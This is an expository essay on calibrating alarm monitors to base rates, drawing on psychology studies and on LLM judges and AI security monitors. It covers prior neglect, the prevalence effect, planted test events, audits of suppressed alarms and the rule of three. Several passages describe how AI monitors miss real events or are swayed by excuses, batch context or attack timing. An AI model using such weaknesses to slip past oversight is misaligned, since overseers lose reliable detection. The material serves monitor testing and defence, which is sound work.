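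Several recent papers include parts of a two-way test. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* compared how far models' log-odds moved with how far they should have moved, given the models' own likelihoods. In every model, the log-odds moved too little on average, by 0.30 to 0.48 of the correct amount. At 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by 99 multiplies them by only about 9. These models had at most 15 billion parameters and had not been trained to follow instructions, so current ones may do better.

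In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini decide which studies belonged in five research reviews, with and without telling them the base rate. The base rate, the share of studies that did belong, ranged from 2.9% to 53% across the reviews. When the models judged one study at a time, adding the base rate to the prompt changed 0.9–2.3% of Llama's decisions and 0.5–6.3% of GPT-5-mini's. When Llama judged 20 studies at once, adding the base rate changed none of its 6,642 decisions.

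This suggests that the models largely ignored the base rate, but it doesn't prove that they did. Many studies may have been easy to classify, and the models might have guessed the share from the selection criteria. A stricter test would show the models the same studies twice, first with a stated share of 3% and then with 50%.

Expectations learned in training seem to have much more influence. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) tested ten models on medical images of normal anatomy and of rare variants. Average accuracy was 73% on the normal images and 34% on the rare ones. On the rare images, models gave the answer for normal anatomy 41–69% of the time. Three medical students got 83% of the rare images right. The models may have seen the unusual feature and overruled it, or missed it and guessed. To find out which, testers could make the feature steadily more obvious.

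Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that when a prompt suggested an answer to an arithmetic problem, nine models gave their own initial beliefs only 0.20 to 0.65 of the weight they should have had. In one example, a calculator reports that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when it is 127. In logic puzzles, models that correctly rejected a suggested answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93–100% of the time when solving the problem. It is therefore better to test whether an excuse for an abnormal reading changes a monitor's decision than to ask the monitor whether the excuse is believable.

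Together, these results suggest that a model doesn't give all context the same weight, so testers can't measure one weight and correct it. The same model may neglect a base rate in the prompt, rely too much on what is typical in its training data and accept a suggested answer too readily. Testers should therefore give the monitor context in the same form it will receive in use.

The subject also affects how often a model changes its verdict. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that most models judging whether content was safe kept their verdicts on a large majority of samples when given new context. They changed their verdicts more often on samples with rarer words, which they had probably seen less often in training.

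Irrelevant context can also change a decision. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, had five small models judge the same 2,000 items in batches of 25, then reshuffled the batches. On two tasks, spotting harmful comments and grading short answers, 11–22% of decisions changed. Rewording the instructions or renaming the items' labels changed far fewer. Overall accuracy barely moved because some items shifted up and others down, so an average score would have hidden the problem. In models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, 6–15% of decisions changed. A monitor that sorts alerts in batches to save money may therefore dismiss an alert because of the others in its batch.

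### The prevalence effect

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded stronger evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, perhaps because the feedback kept reminding them how rare targets were. The average shift may be exaggerated, since smaller studies tended to report larger ones.

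Bayes' rule recommends demanding stronger evidence for rarer targets. A fall from 50% to 1% in the share of bags with a target lowers the prior log-odds by 4.6. The standard model assumes that the evidence from bags with and without a target follows two bell curves of equal width. Under this model, a searcher who minimizes errors and misses 11% of targets when half of the bags contain one would miss 72% when only 1% do. People in experiments typically miss 30–40%, so they raise their standard of evidence less than this ideal searcher would.

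But minimising the number of errors is the wrong goal if missing a bomb is much worse than searching a bag needlessly. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, that difference cancels the lower base rate, and a searcher should demand no more evidence when 1% of bags contain a bomb than when half do and both errors are equally bad. The prevalence effect is therefore partly a reasonable response to base rates, but searchers may not be fully accounting for how much worse a miss is.

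*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people also look at fewer objects per image when targets are rare. Lowering the alarm threshold can't recover evidence that nobody looked at. An AI agent that investigates alerts could have the same problem if it stops searching the logs too soon.

Evidence that language models show the effect is mixed. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) hid harmful sentences among harmless ones and asked small models to list the harmful ones. Llama 3 8B found a smaller share of the harmful sentences when they made up 5% of the text than when they made up half. People similarly find a smaller share of targets when targets are rare.

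Hida and colleagues found a different pattern when Llama 3.3 70B judged studies in batches rather than one at a time. It accepted more studies in the four reviews where fewer than a fifth belonged, but its acceptance rate fell by 25 percentage points in the one review where about half belonged. The model may have been tending to accept a moderate share of each batch, though a single balanced review is weak evidence. GPT-5-mini also accepted fewer studies in the balanced review, but its acceptance rate did not shift in a consistent direction in the others.

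A model that handles each alert in a new conversation can't use earlier alerts to learn that real events are rare. It could learn this in a long conversation, or if its developers retrained it on mostly false alarms. Testers can check whether it has by placing the same real event among different numbers of false alarms and comparing the model's verdicts.

### When the base rate changes

If only the base rate has changed, engineers can recalibrate a monitor without retraining it:

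new odds = old odds × new prior odds / old prior odds

Suppose developers tuned a monitor on a test set in which half the alerts were real, and it rates an alert 90% likely to be real, which is odds of 9 to 1. On a network where only 1% of alerts are real, the odds for the same alert should be 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%.

*HALLMARK* (2026) shows how much the base rate matters for language models that check whether citations are genuine. At a 2% base rate of bad citations, only 4% of the citations GPT-5.1 flagged were bad, so a flag roughly doubled the odds that a citation was bad. For some models that caught at least 89% of bad citations, the share was even lower because they also flagged so many good ones.

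If the meaning of a reading has changed, as it did for large supermarket purchases in fraud detection in spring 2020, engineers have to re-estimate the likelihood ratios from recent cases as well as apply the correction.

Operators can check whether the base rate has changed by adding up the probabilities the monitor has reported and comparing the total with the number of events that occurred. If the total for a year is 10 and 20 events occur, something has probably changed, since chance alone would produce at least that many only about once in 300 years. If the total is 1 and two events occur, the evidence of a change is weak, since chance would produce at least that many about one year in four. When events are very rare, much of the damage might already have happened by the time the record proved that the base rate had risen.

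A monitor's own record can also be misleading because some outcomes are missing from it, as with blocked card payments. If the monitor suppresses alerts about real events and nobody discovers those events, the base rate appears to fall, and recalibrating makes the monitor suppress even more alerts. With a language model, it seems safer to adjust the probability after the model produces it than to put the new base rate in the prompt, because the prompt changed decisions so little in Hida and colleagues' experiment.

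### Finding the missed events

Airport X-ray software occasionally inserts a false image of a weapon into the picture of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. Airports can use these records to estimate how many weapons their screeners miss. Engineers can test an automated monitor in a similar way by feeding simulated readings into the live system along with that day's real context.

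Planted threats make targets more common, which can change how people search. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked added bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. A test with many planted weapons may therefore underestimate how often screeners would miss real ones if none were planted. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection beyond what two readers achieved.

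A human attacker would choose the moment when context made an attack seem least likely, so tests for such attacks shouldn't all be timed at random. Some should coincide with a military exercise or arrive with a note about planned maintenance. Everyone who might respond also needs a quick way to identify a test, because a simulated attack on live displays caused the missile scare of November 1979.

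A silent trial, like the one for COMPOSER-LLM, lets researchers examine alerts that a new monitor would have suppressed while the old system still protects people. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, researchers ran a model for six months on 1,052 admissions to children's heart services and later compared its predictions with how long the patients stayed. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a similar trial in which radiologists could not see the AI's results and so could not rely on them too heavily.

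Silent trials work best for common events. A trial of 1,052 cases would most likely contain no examples of an event that happens once in 10,000 cases. Methods also vary, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance for silent trials in healthcare.

Once a monitor is in use, its operators can audit a random sample of the alarms it suppressed, investigating each as if it had sounded. Suppose a monitor suppresses 100,000 alarms a year, and an audit of 1,000 finds two real events. That 0.2% rate implies about 200 missed events a year. If the alarms that sounded that year included 300 real events, the monitor is suppressing about 40% of the real events its sensors detect. The audit can't find events for which the sensors gave no alarming reading.

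Using a second language model as the auditor is cheaper but can badly distort the result. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a model checking the work of AI agents handling transactions caught only about a fifth of their failures. If such a checker flags 10% of cases and raises no false alarms, the true failure rate is about 50%. If it flags none, the true rate could be almost anything, and only independent checks by people can narrow it down.

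False accusations distort the estimate in the other direction. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that if 0.1% of items break a rule and a checker wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags will be wrong. People should therefore confirm the events that an automated auditor finds and check a random sample of those it clears.

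### How many real events are enough?

Suppose a monitor has caught every one of n real events. Its true miss rate m may still be above zero, because the chance of catching all n is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest miss rate that remains plausible with 95% confidence. For more than about 30 events, the answer is close to

m = 3 / n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a monitor that has gone 30 events without a miss could still have a true miss rate of about 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 events without a miss, or about 475 with one miss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught all 50 real security alerts in one of the tests described earlier, so its true miss rate on such alerts could still be nearly 6%.

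The rule also applies to audits. If the audit of 1,000 suppressed alarms had found no real events, up to 0.3% of all suppressed alarms could still be real. Out of 100,000 suppressed alarms, that is up to 300 real events, as many as the monitor caught.

Testers can use less data if they accept a weaker guarantee. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to set a monitor's threshold from labelled cases so that its error rate stays below a chosen limit on average. Applied to misses, the formula requires at least 99 real events for a limit of 1%. The average is over the samples that testers might have collected, so the monitor they end up with may exceed the limit. Both methods also assume that future events resemble the ones in the test, so results from three hundred variations on one attack provide little evidence about another kind of attack.

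Missile warning systems have never faced a real nuclear attack, so the rule of three gives no upper limit on their miss rate. Three hundred simulated attacks could show only that a system rarely misses the kinds of attack its designers imagined.

A two-way test is still possible because it examines how a monitor responds to information, which doesn't require a real attack. Engineers could give a warning program the same radar tracks, first with reports of friendly relations and then with reports of a crisis, and measure how far its estimate moves. Nobody knows the true base rates, so the engineers couldn't say the change should be exactly 4.6, but they could check that it stays within a range agreed beforehand. They could also check that no amount of friendly news stops a strong reading from reaching the officers on duty.
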